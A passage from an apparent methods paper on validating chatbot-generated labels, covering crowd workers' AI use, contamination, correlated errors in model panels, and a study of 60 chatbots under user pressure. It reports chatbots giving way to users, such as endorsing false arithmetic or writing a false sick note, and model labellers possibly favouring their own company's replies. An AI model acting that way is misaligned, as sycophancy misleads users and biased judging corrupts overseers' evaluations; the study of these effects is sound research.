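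People can avoid this by labelling first and seeing the model's answer afterwards, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt*. An expert then reviewed the texts on which the people and the model disagreed, and the revised labels became the reference. This kind of review can correct many errors, but it misses any text to which the people and the model gave the same wrong label.

### Chatbots behind crowd workers' labels

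People paid to label text may use a chatbot to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarising task on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text. The figure may not apply to labelling, because summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot.

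Newer estimates vary widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones with about 50 people on each of two platforms. They suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and by more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They inferred chatbot use mainly from signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm any individual case.

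Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed chatbot use more directly by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which is the form labelling usually takes.

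The 1% could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high, because GPT-5.6 Luna identified the assisted submissions and people checked its labels on only 100 submissions. If it wrongly flagged one unassisted submission in 200, half of the reported cases would be false.

The effect on a validation score depends on what share of the labels come from a chatbot. Suppose a model agrees with genuine human labels 70% of the time, and some workers paste in that same model's answers. Measured agreement barely changes if 1% of the labels are pasted, but it rises to 80% if a third are and to 94% if four fifths are.

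Low average use of AI does not protect every project, because a few workers account for most of it. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. A project that hired five workers at random from this pool would have about a 23% chance of including at least one from that group. Payment records would not reveal them, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke a clear ban on AI. Most of the studies of chatbot conversations described above avoided this risk because the authors labelled the validation samples themselves.

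AI companies have the same problem with the people who rate their chatbots. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that firms working for OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI in their work. Contractors on one project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, including on whether they are too sycophantic. Internal documents forbid reviewers to use AI, even for grammar. The report relies on a few anonymous contractors and does not estimate how common the practice is. If it is common, some of the "human" preferences that shape new models come from older models. The report also shows that people read some ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, so there is a precedent for having people check its usage labels on real conversations.

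### Test data that the model has already seen

A model can score well on a public dataset because its training data included the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes three cases, in which the training data included the codebook, the texts or, most seriously, the labels. *Data Contamination* (2022) showed that a model can memorise labels and reproduce them later under some conditions. Its score then partly measures memory and is a poor guide to how well it will label new texts.

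Training a model on a test set's texts without their labels may do little to inflate its score. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) tried this and found no measurable inflation. A standard statistical test for contamination still flagged the model, so a positive result from such a test doesn't prove that a score is too high.

*Task Contamination* (2023) found that on classification tasks the models could not have seen, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gave the most common label. That conclusion is out of date. In the political science study described above, Nakamura, Tan and Yean created new labels for their comparison, and most of the models still agreed with those labels about as well as people did, which memorisation can't explain. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by labelling new texts for validation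 instead of picking a labeller by its score on a public benchmark.

### Labellers trained alike

Many researchers run several models and take the majority label, expecting the models' mistakes to cancel out. That works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

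The effect on a panel of labellers can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If a panel has $k$ models and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar{\phi}$ (phi), then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini.

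A label counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the majority of 100 people. Those people were often divided, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Part of the correlation may come from the prompt, which named the three categories without defining them. The models overused "contradiction", and a fuller codebook might have corrected that.

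Mixing companies may help less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$ (rho), then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

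Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. In the study's data, shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. A more accurate second model may therefore be more useful than one from a different company.

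Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. The researcher gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. A similar check could work for labels if the researcher asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a reply validates a feeling and whether it fails to. This check would miss any case where both models are consistently wrong.

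Models sometimes agree with each other less than people do, as in Goodall and colleagues' study of rituals. But researchers can't assume that a given panel of models is independent, and its shared error is hard to measure. One approach is to compare the panel's labels with a trusted set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the people or models that produced the trusted set share the panel's biases, the result will be wrong without any warning. The paper offers a way to estimate that overlap, but every real panel it tested violated the method's assumptions.

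### Sixty chatbots under social pressure

Parikh's study, *Conduct Under Pressure*, was open to most of these risks and checked for several of them. It tested 60 models from 13 companies in scenes where a user pushes for something the model should not give, such as agreement that 5 × 9 is 54, or a doctor's note for a sick day the user didn't take. Within each scene, every model received the same four user messages, whatever it replied.

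Six models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, labelled the transcripts, and a label counted if at least three of them assigned it. Newer chatbots gave way less often, and how they held their position depended on the company. In the first three scenes, Anthropic's models held firm while naming the user's feeling in 77% of conversations, compared with 41% for all models. Six of the 17 categories for manner differed between companies by more than chance would explain.

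The three companies that supplied the labellers also made many of the 60 models under study, which included five of the six labellers. Parikh removed the names from the transcripts, but a labeller could still have recognised or preferred a familiar style. If Claude models are more likely to label a reply as empathetic when Claude wrote it, part of Anthropic's 77% reflects that bias.

The six model labellers agreed with each other more about the manner of 50 held-out transcripts (alpha 0.66) than Parikh and two student assistants did (0.46). As Kohli's results show, the models' higher agreement could reflect similar training as well as accurate reading.

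### Checks on the labellers

Parikh first repeated the analysis three times, each time leaving out one company's two labellers. All six differences between companies remained significant. Company accounted for 59% of the variation in naming feelings with all the labellers and 57% without Anthropic's. This is good evidence that leniency towards a labeller's own company did not create the result. It can't exclude an error common to all three companies' models, because the four remaining labellers would still share it.

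Parikh also checked the labels without a model, using simple text searches. Besides the search for empathetic phrases mentioned above, Parikh searched for phrases in which a chatbot refers to itself. This search ranked the chatbots much as the labels for citing their own nature or rules did, with a correlation of 0.75, so the chatbots' wording does differ. But labels based only on stock phrases would match a phrase search just as well, so this check can't show that the labellers recognised empathy. It also covers only two of the six categories.

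Parikh then wrote six new scenes and registered the predictions before running them. Four of the six categories again differed between companies. This makes it less likely that the original findings were accidents of the first three scenes. However, the same models applied the same codebook, so a consistent misreading would also have recurred.

Only the human labels could reveal an error shared by all six models. The table shows how many of the 50 held-out transcripts each coder marked as holding firm while naming the user's feeling, before anyone revised the human labels.

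| Maker of the chatbot | Transcripts | Model majority | Parikh | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Google | 11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best evidence that the difference is real comes from the two students, who never saw the models' labels and both marked nearly all of Anthropic's transcripts and few of OpenAI's. Parikh's own first labels hardly show the difference, marking three of Anthropic's ten transcripts and three of OpenAI's 15. The human labels give much weaker support for the category most associated with Google's chatbots, in which a chatbot cites its own nature or rules. The models marked four of Google's 11 transcripts, Parikh and the first student marked two each, and the second student marked none. Parikh acknowledges that 50 transcripts can rule out only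 a large bias towards one company.

Each labeller agreed closely with Parikh's independent labels on the simpler question of whether a chatbot held its position or gave way, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91 on 198 transcripts. Parikh's labels are only one person's judgement, but the high agreement makes the finding about newer models more reliable than most of the findings about manner.

### The revised human labels

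Parikh compared the three people's labels for manner with the models' and ruled on the differences, accepting 113 labels and rejecting 73. At least three of the six models had already proposed 112 of the accepted labels. Parikh's revised labels agreed with the models' majority at 0.83, but Parikh says this figure is partly circular.

Parikh offers one piece of evidence that the additions were right. One of the students began after Parikh had made the revisions and never saw the models' labels. The revisions raised the agreement between Parikh's labels and that student's from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warning the user. This suggests that the models had found real cases that Parikh had overlooked.

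However, Parikh also trained the students. If that training came after the revision, Parikh could have passed the models' interpretation of the categories on to the student. The other student's labels for warning agreed with the models' at only 0.38. A cleaner procedure would have mixed the models' proposals with labels that nobody had proposed, without telling the person ruling on them which were which.

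The revision also changed the result of the alternative annotator test, which compares a model with each human coder. Four of the six labellers passed against the original human labels, but none passed against the revised ones. The models' labels had not changed, but the revision made the human coders agree more closely with each other, so each coder became harder to beat. The earlier passes show only that the models could stand in for coders who often disagreed, which is a low standard. The later failures are also hard to interpret, because the closer agreement came from one person's rulings.

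Parikh then had three models rule on the same cases, and their rulings agreed with Parikh's at 0.84 to 0.89. All three had also been labellers, so they were partly judging their own proposals. The agreement shows that models can reproduce Parikh's decisions, but it is not evidence that the decisions were correct.

### One author and a shared blind spot

Suppose all six labellers treat a stock phrase such as "that sounds hard" as naming a feeling, even when the rest of the reply ignores the user. Leaving out a company, the phrase search and the new scenes would all fail to reveal this. Human coders could reveal it only if they had learned the category independently, but here one person wrote the codebook, revised it after comparing labels with the models, trained the other coders and settled the disagreements.

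The same person wrote the scenes and decided what each chatbot ought to do, which can affect the results. In the scene where a nursing student plans to drop out, chatbots gave way in 83% of conversations, usually by apologising for their warnings, which many readers would consider reasonable. Differences between companies explain 44% of the variation in giving way in the second set, but 30% without that scene. Some results depend less on these judgements. For example, newer chatbots still gave way less often when Parikh counted only real endorsements of a bad plan.

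Claude models also helped to run the labelling, build the analysis and draft the paper, which found Anthropic's chatbots the least likely to give way. Leaving out Anthropic's labellers tests the labels but not the analysis. Other researchers can check the analysis because Parikh published the transcripts, codebook, labels and scripts. A second team with its own coders could label a new random sample without seeing the existing labels. Testing future labellers would require new transcripts, because those models may have trained on the published labels.
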